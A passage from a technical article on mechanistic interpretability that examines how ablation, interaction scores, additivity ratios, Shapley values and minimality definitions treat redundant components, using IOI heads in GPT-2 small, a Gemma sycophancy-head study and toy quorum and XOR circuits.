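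The bound also suggests that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are very similar. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect and calculated the rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
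| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the agreement task, one word changes between singular and plural, and the two rankings are almost identical. On IOI, the correlation is much lower with three unrelated names than with swapped names, although the model and the behaviour are the same.

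The rankings can agree and still omit important heads. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so the comparison can miss the heads that detect the repetition. The noising ranking then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when three unrelated names are used instead. Similar prompts reduce the interaction partly because they leave some of the mechanism unchanged.

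Some benchmarks also contain very little interaction. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that turns small programs into network weights. Tracr gives each program variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, so components seldom affect one another's contributions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these transformers and found |INT| below 0.00001 in every test for 99 of them. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. A method could therefore do well on this benchmark and still fail on a model with many backups.

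### Heads in the IOI circuit

In the IOI circuit, important heads change places in the ranking, so the low rank correlation is not due only to unimportant heads. The table gives Vaidyanathan and colleagues' averages for the logit margin over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt.

| Head | Group | Noising effect (NIE) | Denoising effect (PIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
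| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.378 | 0.821 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.113 | 0.481 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | +1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.451 | 0.001 | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth under noising. The margin differs by about 3.68 between the clean and corrupted prompts. Restoring 9.9 alone recovers 70% of this difference, and restoring everything except 9.9 recovers 92%. This is close to an OR between 9.9 and the rest of the model. But as in the Nobel example, the clean output of 9.9 depends on earlier heads, so the 70% doesn't mean that 9.9 could find the name without them.

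Head 9.6 has the second-largest denoising effect, but removing it from the intact model raises the margin by 0.473, so a test based on signed damage would discard it.

The S-inhibition, induction and previous-token heads in the table show the opposite pattern, with large noising effects and almost no denoising effect. This is probably because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain the right name, so the name movers can't copy it even when denoising restores the signal that a name repeats or the signal that steers them.

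Neither ranking therefore recovers the whole circuit. The top 26 heads under noising include 19 of the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the top 26 under denoising include 14. Together the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads, but they also include at least 12 heads from outside it. The missing three are the two negative name movers and 11.2, which have negative effects in both directions, so they fall near the bottom of both rankings. Ranking by the absolute size of the effect would help find them.

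### Why the sign can mislead

A negative INT suggests an OR and a positive INT suggests an AND, but only for components that raise the score. Suppose a component lowers the score by 1, but only when another component is active. Noising it raises the score by 1, so its noising effect is −1. Denoising it alone doesn't change the score, so INT is −1, the same as for a member of an OR, even though both components are needed to lower the score.

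INT also combines a component's interactions with everything that bypasses it into one number, even though those interactions can differ. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have a positive INT, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that their interactions with S-inhibition head 8.6 have opposite signs on the damage scale, −0.503 for 5.5 and +0.630 for 10.7. Removing 8.6 makes 5.5 less helpful, because 8.6 passes on information from 5.5. Removing 8.6 also halves the harm done by 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62.

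A negative INT doesn't identify a component's partners either. Head 10.10 has an INT of −0.368, but it doesn't appear to back up the name movers, because its effect hardly changes when they are all removed (see the previous section). Finding which components are redundant with it requires removing it together with particular heads or groups.

### Sums and quorums

Some groups aren't detected by either removal or restoration, as the earlier toy examples showed. The table applies both tests to one member of each earlier structure, with a threshold of 0.05.

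| Structure | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two | 0 | 1 | −1 | OR |
| AND of two | 1 | 0 | +1 | AND |
| Sum of fifty parts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | None |
| Quorum of four out of eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The definition of an ADDER gate fits the sum, but the sorting rule never finds its edges.

Suppose a behaviour needs any k of n components. Noising one component has an effect only if k = n, and denoising one has an effect only if k = 1. If k is between 1 and n, neither test detects the components.

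An INT of zero therefore doesn't prove that components act independently. For a member of the quorum, the four runs have eight, seven, one and zero active members and score 1, 1, 0 and 0, so INT is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The score jumps between three and four active members, but INT only compares eight with seven and one with zero.

Greedy search can detect part of the quorum because its earlier deletions stay in place. Combined ACDC would delete the first three members it tests, because the five that remain after noising are enough to keep the behaviour and denoising three is not enough to restore it. Denoising a fourth would restore the behaviour, so the search keeps the other five. If noising and denoising run separately in the same order, noising keeps the last four members and denoising keeps the last five. The sorting rule then labels four members ADDER and one OR, and leaves three unlabelled,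 although all eight have the same role. In the sum, combined ACDC measures a total change of 0.04 for each part, which is below the 0.05 threshold, so it deletes all fifty.

Starting from a partly restored run would reveal the quorum. If exactly three members are active, denoising any other member restores the behaviour, and if exactly four are active, noising any one of them destroys it. The random-order joint removals described in the previous section can find such a starting point. No starting point helps with the sum, because each part changes the score by 0.02 regardless of which others are active. Its parts have to be noised or denoised in groups.

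## Measuring interaction and dividing credit within a group

Once an experimenter knows which components form a group, the simplest complete report lists each component's individual effect and the group's joint effect, with errors, all measured on the same prompts. Papers often reduce this list to one number for the group or one for each member. These summaries all lose information, and some can make a group look like its opposite.

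### The additivity ratio

The additivity ratio of a group S is the joint effect divided by the summed single effects:

A(S) = d(S) / Σ d(c), over all c in S.

If the single effects are positive, the damage is superadditive when the ratio is above 1 and subadditive when it is below 1. The ratio is 1 for the sum of fifty parts, 1/2 for the AND of two, and 1.9 for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. It is undefined for the OR and the quorum, where the single effects add up to zero.

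Single effects close to zero cause almost as much trouble for the ratio. Suppose two interchangeable heads have measured single effects of 0.01 each, with standard errors of 0.01, and removing both does damage of 1. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects is 50, but the 95% interval for the sum runs from about −0.008 to 0.048. The data therefore fit any ratio above about 21, as well as some negative ratios. The interaction, 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, has a margin of error of only about 0.03 if the joint effect is measured equally precisely.

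Single effects with mixed signs also make the ratio unstable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured single effects of 0.294, −0.473 and 0.378 for the three name movers, which sum to 0.199. If the joint effect were 0.6, the ratio would be about 3, mostly because the negative effect shrinks the sum.

If a score has a ceiling, the ratio can be too high, and if it has a floor, the ratio can be too low. In the earlier example of fifty heads that each add 0.2 to a margin of 10, the ratio is exactly 1 when measured on the margin. It is about 1,000 when measured on the probability of the right answer, because that probability starts so close to 1 that removing one head hardly changes it. For the floor, suppose a model is always right on a task where chance is 50%, and removing either of two heads lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points. Removing both can lower it by at most 50 points without pushing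 the model below chance, so the ratio is at most 0.63, even if the heads contribute independently to the margin.

Low ratios have a useful limit. If no single effect is negative and removing more components never reduces the damage, the joint effect is at least as large as the largest single effect, which is at least as large as the average. So

A(S) ≥ 1/n

for a group of n components. A lower ratio shows that removing more components sometimes does less damage. The simplest example is a balanced pair, in which one component pushes an activation up, the other pushes it down by the same amount, and any net push ruins the answer. Removing either one does damage of 1, removing both does none, and the ratio is 0.

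### Head groups in the sycophancy study

*Gotta Catch them all* reports additivity ratios for attention heads in Gemma-2-9B-it, an open language model from Google. The paper used 948 situations that put social pressure on the model, with instructions that made it agree out of warmth, a wish for approval, or fear of conflict. It zeroed heads and measured the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities from those of the intact model. It first zeroed 96 heads in six layers one at a time. For 26 of them, zeroing the head changed the output more under the warmth instructions than under the other two, and no head was selective for approval or conflict avoidance.

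The paper then removed six pairs of heads under the warmth instructions.

| Heads | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Ratio | The paper's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.740 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.507 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.426 | Synergistic |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.235 | Strongly redundant |
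| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.277 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.161 | Strongly redundant |

The paper attributes the low ratios to the heads compensating for one another. But compensation within a pair should produce a high ratio, because a backup makes a head's single effect smaller, as *HydraHead* (2026) notes.

The other explanations predict different ratios for two heads:

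| Explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Each head makes up for the other | Above 1 |
| The heads work in series | Between 1/2 and 1 |
| The damage is close to its maximum | Between 1/2 and 1 |
| The heads' effects partly cancel | Between 0 and 1 |

All three low ratios are below 1/2, so removing both heads did less damage than removing the more important one alone. The sums in the first table imply that removing head 22.9 alone caused a divergence of about 0.0095, roughly twice the divergence from removing it together with head 18.5. Cancelling effects can produce this result, but series connections and saturation can't. Heads outside the pair could also produce it if they respond much more strongly to losing both heads than to losing one.

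The squaring in KL divergence, described earlier, makes cancellation especially plausible. Two heads that shift the logits by equal amounts and don't interact have a ratio of

1 + cosine of the angle between their shifts.

The low ratios would need cosines between −0.72 and −0.84, and the high ones between 0.43 and 0.74. All six pairs could therefore consist of heads that do not interact. One could test this by comparing the logit change from the joint removal with the sum of the changes from the two single removals.

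The paper also removed two larger groups, without listing their members or giving error bars.

| Mode | Six heads: joint | Six heads: sum | Ratio | Ten heads: joint | Ten heads: sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.0057 | 0.0322 | 0.176 | 0.0696 | 0.0723 | 0.963 |
| Approval | 0.0023 | 0.0138 | 0.169 | 0.0519 | 0.0350 | 1.483 |
| Conflict avoidance | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.239 | 0.0606 | 0.0479 | 1.267 |

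The paper again attributes the top-six result to the heads compensating for each other "almost entirely". The ratios are just above the limit of 1/6, or 0.167, so series connections and saturation are possible this time. For approval, though, they would require all six heads to have nearly identical effects by coincidence. No single effect could exceed the joint effect of 0.00233, and six such effects can add up to 0.01383 only if each is at least 0.00218. In the paper's table of selected heads from layer 22, single effects for approval range from 0.001 to 0.012, so cancellation again seems more likely.

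The jump in the ratio from six heads to ten is also hard to interpret. If the ten include the six, the other four have single effects about two to three times as large on average. Those four could account for most of the joint effect by themselves, whether or not they interact with the six. Removing only those four would show whether they do.

For warmth, the ten heads together produced 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer. The shares were 1.6% for approval and 1.7% for conflict avoidance. The paper cites this as confirmation that the behaviour is widely distributed. But removing a full layer damages much more than sycophancy, so even all the relevant heads might account for only a small share. The shares also look smaller because the measured effect scales with the square of the logit shift. If that relationship held for changes this large, shares of 1.6% to 4.4% would correspond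 to logit shifts 13% to 21% as large as the shift from removing the layer.

Cancellation can also occur on a score that isn't squared. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, and removed all 15 pairs of its six circuit heads. For the pair with the largest interaction, the single effects on the logit difference summed to 2.244, but the joint effect was 0.732. At least one of the two heads must have a single effect of 1.12 or more, which is larger than the joint effect, so removing the other head as well restores part of the score.

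That paper, like the one on sycophancy, calls subadditive damage "redundancy", which is the opposite of how Aghilar and colleagues use the word, so readers need to check the formula before relying on the word.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value divides the joint effect among the members of a group. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to share what a group of players earns together. For components, one removes the group one member at a time and records how much the damage rises at each step. A member's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

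φ(c) = average of d(P ∪ {c}) − d(P),

where P is the set of members removed before c. The values add up to the joint effect. A component that never changes the damage gets zero, and two components with interchangeable effects get the same value.

In the OR of two, the first removal does nothing and the second causes damage of 1. Each member is removed second in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1/2. In the quorum, the fifth removal causes all the damage. Each of the eight members is removed fifth in one eighth of the orders, so each gets one eighth of the credit. Each part of the sum gets 0.02 because its effect is the same in every order.

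| Structure | Single effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| OR of two | 0 | 1/2 |
| AND of two | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum of fifty parts | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Quorum of four out of eight | 0 | 1/8 |
| Balanced pair | 1 | 0 |

Shapley values reveal the redundant members that removing one component at a time misses. They also work when the members have unequal roles. If the behaviour needs either c alone or a and b together, c gets 2/3 of the credit and the other two get 1/6 each.

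But they do not show why a component matters, since members of the OR and the AND get the same value. They also miss the balanced pair, which single removal finds easily. Removing either member first does damage of 1, and removing the other second repairs that damage, so each member's average is zero.

A threshold on Shapley values, like a threshold on single effects, can discard every member of a large group. In any OR or quorum of n members, each member has a Shapley value of 1/n, so a threshold of τ = 0.05 discards every member of an OR of 21. It also discards all fifty parts of the sum, as before. Dividing each component into smaller ones lowers the values further.

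Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to the filters in image classifiers, each of which detects one pattern across an image. They removed filters by mean ablation. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, removing the ten with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. For four kinds of object, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also reduced recognition more than removing those with the largest effects when removed alone.

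These experiments show that the filters with the highest values are important, but they don't test whether filters with low values are dispensable, which is what matters for a discarded set.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A group of n components has n! removal orders, so Ghorbani and Zou averaged over random ones. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the basic method needed around 100,000 samples per filter, or about 300 million evaluations of the network. They cut this to under 10,000 samples for most filters by concentrating on those whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. They reduced the computation roughly another tenfold by assuming that further removals do nothing once performance has fallen below a set level. That shortcut is risky for a network like the IOI circuit, where removing more heads can raise the score again.

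A group of attention heads takes less compute to study. When either of two heads is enough on its own, ablating one of them raises the damage by either 0 or 1, so averaging over 2,500 random orders gives a standard error of 0.01. Doing this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 360,000 ablations, or about two hours at the speed Gong and colleagues report.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) instead uses a pairwise approximation for the 704 heads of TinyLlama, tested on 500 school mathematics problems. It finds that the most important heads are in the middle layers. The usual pairwise approximation adds half of each of a component's pair interactions to its individual effect. This gives the right value for an OR of two, but it gives zero for every member of the quorum and for each component in an OR of three, where the true value is 1/3.

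### Redundancy and synergy that cancel

Two components can be redundant in one state of the network and both necessary in another. In the quorum, take any two members, a and b. If three of the other six are removed, five members remain and the behaviour survives the loss of a or b but not both, so the two form an OR. If a fourth is also removed, four members remain and losing either a or b destroys the behaviour, so they form an AND.

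The interaction between a and b after removing a set A is

I(a, b | A) = d(A ∪ {a, b}) − d(A ∪ {a}) − d(A ∪ {b}) + d(A).

In the quorum, this is +1 when A contains three members, −1 when it contains four, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index, a common measure for pairs, averages these values, giving each size of A equal weight. The +1 and −1 cancel, so the index is zero, as it is for two parts of the sum.

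Aghilar and colleagues score redundancy and synergy separately. In terms of damage, a pair's redundancy score is its largest positive interaction over all sets A, and its synergy score is the absolute value of its most negative one.

| Structure | Average interaction | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of two | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of fifty parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
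| Quorum of four out of eight | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced pair | −2 | 0 | 2 |

They also prove that pair indices fail on the earlier predictor that needs all three of its bits. One family gives zero for every pair. Another spreads the three-way effect over the pairs and assigns each a value of magnitude 1/4, which looks like an ordinary interaction between two bits.

For individual components, they instead measure the gain from adding a component to every set of the others. The smallest gain is the unique part. The gain from adding the component to the empty set, minus the smallest gain, is the redundant part. The largest gain, minus the gain from adding it to the empty set, is the synergistic part. Each of the three bits has a unique part of 0, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of 1/2, which correctly describes information that is useful only in combination.

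However, this profile doesn't distinguish a member of a quorum from a member of an AND. Adding a quorum member to an empty set gains nothing, so its redundant part is zero, and its synergistic part is 1 because it completes any set of three. A member of an AND has the same values. The pair scores are more useful here because they show that quorum members can also replace one another.

Aghilar and colleagues calculated pair scores for ten heads on the IOI task, using all 256 combinations of the other eight heads for each pair. The table gives averages over five sets of prompts.

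| Pair | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |

The results for heads in different groups fit the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, in which duplicate-token and induction heads are alternative routes and the other pairs work in series.

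Subtracting one score from the other would hide that the name movers' two scores have the largest total in the table, 0.437, because their difference is the smallest, 0.107. These scores are averages over three pairs, so some pairs may be mainly redundant and others mainly synergistic. Aghilar and colleagues' caption describes heads with the same role as mostly redundant, although synergy is higher than redundancy in both averages for such pairs.

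The effect of a single head also varied widely with the state of the other nine. Heads 9.9 and 4.11 had patching scores with magnitudes of only 0.05 and 0.02, but their effects varied by 0.81 and 0.48 across all combinations. Scores based on the largest and smallest values are sensitive to noise, so they need error estimates. Noise is probably not the main cause of the large scores in this table, since four of the six rows have one score at or near zero.

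The words "unique", "redundant" and "synergistic" come from partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory that divides up the information several sources carry about a target. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains that the basic theory does not determine the three amounts without an added definition of redundancy. Results from different definitions are therefore not directly comparable. The full decomposition has so many terms that it is impractical for six or more variables, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). A common shortcut, O-information, measures only the balance between synergy and redundancy, so the two can cancel out, just as positive and negative interactions can in an average.

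### Estimating only the interactions that matter

For a small group, the best method is to ablate every subset. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports doing this for sets of five heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which takes 31 ablations per set. In some cases one head accounted for most of the damage, and in others it came from all five together. Quirke also tried to find the important heads by zeroing random sets and fitting a few individual effects to the results. This recovered some dominant heads but not every group of five.

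Larger groups have too many subsets for this, so they need a model that predicts the damage from a limited number of joint ablations. Let aᵢ be 1 if component i is removed and 0 otherwise. A model with single effects and pair interactions predicts

d ≈ Σ xᵢaᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. For the IOI circuit, this has 26 single terms and 325 pair terms. If most of them are close to zero, methods from signal processing can estimate the rest from fewer ablations than there are terms.

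In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) proposes starting with single terms only and testing the predictions on ablations held out from the fit. Pair terms are added only if the remaining error is larger than the noise and the new terms reliably reduce it. On IOI in GPT-2 small, interactions between groups of heads helped. Of the three Erramilli tested, the interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers helped most. In Qwen-2.5-7B, single terms alone explained 98.3% of the variance in how interventions changed the model's tendency to refuse requests, and pair terms brought no detectable improvement.

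This test on new ablations is more informative than an additivity ratio because it shows whether interactions matter across many combinations. But its result applies only to the kinds of combinations tested. If each ablation removes one or two members of the quorum, a model that predicts no damage will be perfectly accurate. The test should include removals as large as those in the final claim.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) finds interactions among more than two components by fitting decision trees to a model's outputs under random removals and extracting the important interactions from the trees. The method relies on the observation that interactions among many components usually come with interactions among smaller subsets of them. It needed about a tenth as many runs as an earlier method, SPEX. On a question-answering task, it found interactions between attention heads within and across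 layers, which allowed more heads to be pruned than ranking them by individual effects did.

The quorum also fits this pattern, although its single effects and pair interactions are zero in the intact model. If half the components are missing at random, removing one more member raises the average damage by 0.27, so a tree can detect each member separately. The balanced pair is harder to detect because, with half the components missing at random, removing one member causes damage as often as it repairs it, and the average effect is zero. Choosing one component at a time by its average effect therefore gives a tree no basis for selecting either member, although ordinary single removal would find both.

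## Deciding which components belong in the circuit

Researchers usually want a circuit to contain no dispensable component. This requirement is clear when every component does a separate job, but when some components can replace one another, it has several meanings that give different circuits for the same behaviour. In the quorum of four out of eight, one definition leaves the circuit empty, another gives 70 equally good circuits of four members, and a third keeps all eight members.

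### What "minimal" can mean

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four definitions. Each starts from a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness, such as requiring the circuit's score to be within 0.1 of the model's. A faithful circuit is:

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail;
- locally minimal if removing any one component makes it fail;
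- subset-minimal if removing any group of components makes it fail;
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer components.

One example is a toy network that reads two bits, x₁ and x₂. It has six components: v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network combines these outputs with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ XOR x₂, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

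| Circuit | Strictest definition it meets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal | v₁ is needed, but v₆ does nothing |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | Removing v₂ or v₃ leaves the other uncancelled, but removing both leaves v₁, which is enough |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | Together they give x₂, and neither does so alone |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works |

In the second row, v₂ and v₃ behave like the balanced pair in the previous section. Each looks essential when removed alone, but the circuit still works when both are removed.

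These definitions are easy to confuse. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C4 — Minimality*, part of an online guide to judging circuit claims, defines a minimal circuit as the smallest sufficient set. But its test removes only one member at a time, which establishes only local minimality, so the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ would pass.

All four definitions apply to the circuit running alone, whereas the one-at-a-time test removes components from the intact model. A component can be necessary in one setting and not in the other. For example, if either a or b is enough to produce the behavior, removing a breaks a circuit that contains only a, but it doesn't break the full model, which still has b.

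### The quorum and Wang's test

Any four of the quorum's eight members are enough, and three are too few. There are 70 ways to choose four members, and each choice gives a circuit that is locally, subset- and cardinally minimal. Removing any one member from a circuit of four breaks the circuit, but the full model still works without that member. Each member appears in 35 of the 70 circuits.

Wang and colleagues' minimality test keeps a component v if removing it matters once some set K of other circuit members has been removed. For the circuit with all eight members, K can be any four members other than v. This leaves v and three others, so removing v as well destroys the behaviour, and all eight members pass the test.

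But circuits with four, five, six or seven members also pass, because K can always be chosen to leave exactly four. The test excludes components that do nothing, but it favours neither a small circuit nor the full group.

Wang and colleagues' completeness requirement is that a circuit respond to every removal as the model does, and only the circuit with all eight members meets it. Suppose a circuit contains seven of the eight, and a set K of four of those seven is removed from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then has three members left and fails, while the model has four left and still works, so the incompleteness score is 1. Smaller circuits fail the requirement in the same way.

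| Requirement | Quorum members in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Each member is necessary to the intact model | None |
| Quasi-minimal | Any four, plus any number of irrelevant components |
| Locally, subset- or cardinally minimal | Any four |
| Each member passes Wang and colleagues' test | Any four or more |
| The same, and the circuit is complete | All eight |

Finding a suitable K is easy here. The other seven members have 128 subsets, and the 35 with exactly four members work, so ten subsets chosen at random have a 96% chance of including at least one that works. In a real network, searching for the K that makes v look most important will also select for noise, so it is best to measure the chosen K again on fresh prompts.

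The sum of fifty parts fails Wang and colleagues' test if the required change is 0.05, because removing a part changes the score by 0.02 whatever K is. A pass-or-fail version of the test avoids this. If a circuit must score at least 0.9, it needs 45 parts. If K is any five parts other than v, removing K leaves 45 parts, which just pass. Removing v as well lowers the score to 0.88, which fails. The same is true for every choice of v, so every part now counts. The sum has in effect become a quorum of 45 out of 50, with about 2.1 million smallest circuits.

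### Overdetermination and INUS conditions

Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone ablated a neural network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces it to the counterfactual theory of causation. In the theory's simplest form, one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first.

By that rule, neither soldier in the earlier firing-squad example caused the prisoner's death. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

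If one soldier's shot kills a prisoner first and another's would have killed him otherwise, this is called preemption. Mueller puts backup heads in this category and expects single ablation to find the first cause but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup doesn't fully make up for the loss of the first cause. If it does, as in Gong and colleagues' construction, removing the first cause has no effect either, and single ablation misses both.

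Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that components with similar effects would usually add up, so each would have a measurable effect. But a threshold can still discard all of them if each effect falls below it, as in the example of the sum of fifty parts.

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed an account that handles redundancy better. He held that a cause is typically an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Suppose again that a behaviour needs either c, or a and b together. Component a is insufficient alone but is a necessary part of the pair. The pair is sufficient for the behaviour but unnecessary, because c would also produce it.

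According to the University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), Mackie's full claim is that a cause is at least an INUS condition, which allows for causes that are sufficient alone. In *Mackie Remixed* (2007), Strevens argues that Mackie's account gives the best treatment of preemption, but he proposes a drastic revision to solve its other problems.

Mechanistic Validity's *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions* applies the idea to circuits. It proposes listing every minimal sufficient set of components, or subset-minimal circuit, and counting how many of these sets contain each component. A component in every set is individually necessary, while one in only some sets is replaceable. The program for doing this does not exist yet.

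The page is also wrong that a component in exactly one minimal sufficient set has no backup. If the circuit is an OR of two components, a and b, the minimal sufficient sets are {a} and {b}. Each component appears in only one set, yet each backs up the other.

Mackie's account and Wang and colleagues' test are closely related. Suppose the score is pass or fail, and adding components never makes a working circuit fail. Then a member v of a circuit C passes the test exactly when it belongs to at least one subset-minimal circuit inside C.

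To see why, first suppose that v belongs to such a circuit, S, and let K be everything in C outside S. Removing K leaves S, which works, and then removing v breaks it. Conversely, suppose that C still works after some set K is removed but fails once v is removed too. Then we can pare down the remaining components, including v, to a subset-minimal circuit, which must contain v because nothing built only from the others works. Both criteria include all eight members of the quorum.

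Mueller also points out that counterfactual dependence doesn't always carry over from one step to the next, which makes it harder to decide what belongs in a circuit. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a component may influence an important member of a circuit without having much effect on the output.

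Mueller examined a published Pythia-70M circuit for continuing numbered lists. It contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but nothing that feeds into that feature. When he searched for what drives the feature rather than the model's answer, he found features that detect numbers, then number sequences, then increasing sequences. Such features belong in an account of how the model builds the signal, even if removing them barely changes the answer.

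### Blocking sets and hitting sets

Hadad and colleagues call a set of components a blocking set if every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. Altering the activations of these components breaks every circuit that excludes all of them. In the quorum, any five members form a blocking set, because a circuit without them has at most three members.

The definition covers every possible circuit, but testing the whole network without a set B is enough if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If the network without B is unfaithful, no smaller circuit without B can be faithful. Under this assumption, blocking sets are the same as jointly necessary sets.

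A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Hadad and colleagues prove that, if faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest set that hits every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Likewise, the smallest set that hits every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set.

One direction of the first result is true by definition, because a faithful circuit includes at least one member of every blocking set. For the converse, suppose that a set H includes at least one member of every blocking set. The components outside H cannot form a blocking set, since H contains none of them. Some circuit inside H must therefore be faithful, and by monotonicity H is faithful too.

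In the quorum, three members are not enough for a circuit because the other five form a blocking set. Four members are enough because only four are left out, which is too few to block, so every blocking set includes at least one of the chosen four. The smallest circuits therefore have four members. The smallest blocking sets have five, because any four members leave out a complete circuit, while any five leave out only three members and so include at least one member of every circuit.

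If a behaviour needs any k of n components, the smallest circuits that produce it have k members, and the smallest sets whose removal stops it have n − k + 1.

| Structure | Size of smallest circuits | How many | Size of smallest blocking sets | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AND of two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of fifty parts, score of at least 0.9 | 45 | 2,118,760 | 6 | 15,890,700 |
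| Quorum of four out of eight | 4 | 70 | 5 | 56 |

The XOR network shows what goes wrong without monotonicity. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the whole network changes its output, so testing only the whole network would suggest that each is a blocking set by itself. The smallest set that hits all five blocking sets contains all five components, although v₁ alone is a faithful circuit. The IOI task in GPT-2 small isn't monotonic under ordinary ablation either, since removing more heads can do less damage.

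Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter test of faithfulness. The circuit must match the model on every input in a region, whatever values the components outside the circuit take, provided those values can occur on inputs from the same region or a larger one. Moving a component into the circuit replaces its range of possible values with one that the test already allowed, so it can't cause a new failure.

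The proof also assumes that activations from different inputs can be combined into another permitted state. This is a strong assumption, because there may be no single input that produces the combination. Under the stricter test, both members of a balanced pair stay in the circuit, since letting either one vary would make the answer wrong.

### Searching for minimal circuits

Hadad and colleagues compare four searches.

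| Search | Faithfulness tests for n components | Result | Result if faithfulness is monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log n | Quasi-minimal circuit | The same |
| One greedy pass | n | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | Subset-minimal circuit |
| Repeated greedy passes | Up to about n² | Locally minimal circuit | Subset-minimal circuit |
| Hitting-set search | Depends on how many sets it tests | No guarantee | Lower bound on circuit size, or the smallest circuit if it runs long enough |

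A greedy pass gives a stronger result when faithfulness is monotonic, because if a group of components could be removed, each of its members could also be removed alone. The four quorum members that the pass keeps therefore form a subset-minimal circuit, regardless of the order of deletion.

Binary search puts the components in order and looks for a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. Such a point exists because the whole network works and the empty one doesn't. For 144 heads this takes about eight tests, but the resulting circuit can contain many unnecessary heads. If eight of the heads form the quorum and the other 136 do nothing, removing heads in a random order leaves a circuit with four quorum members and, on average, about 60 useless heads.

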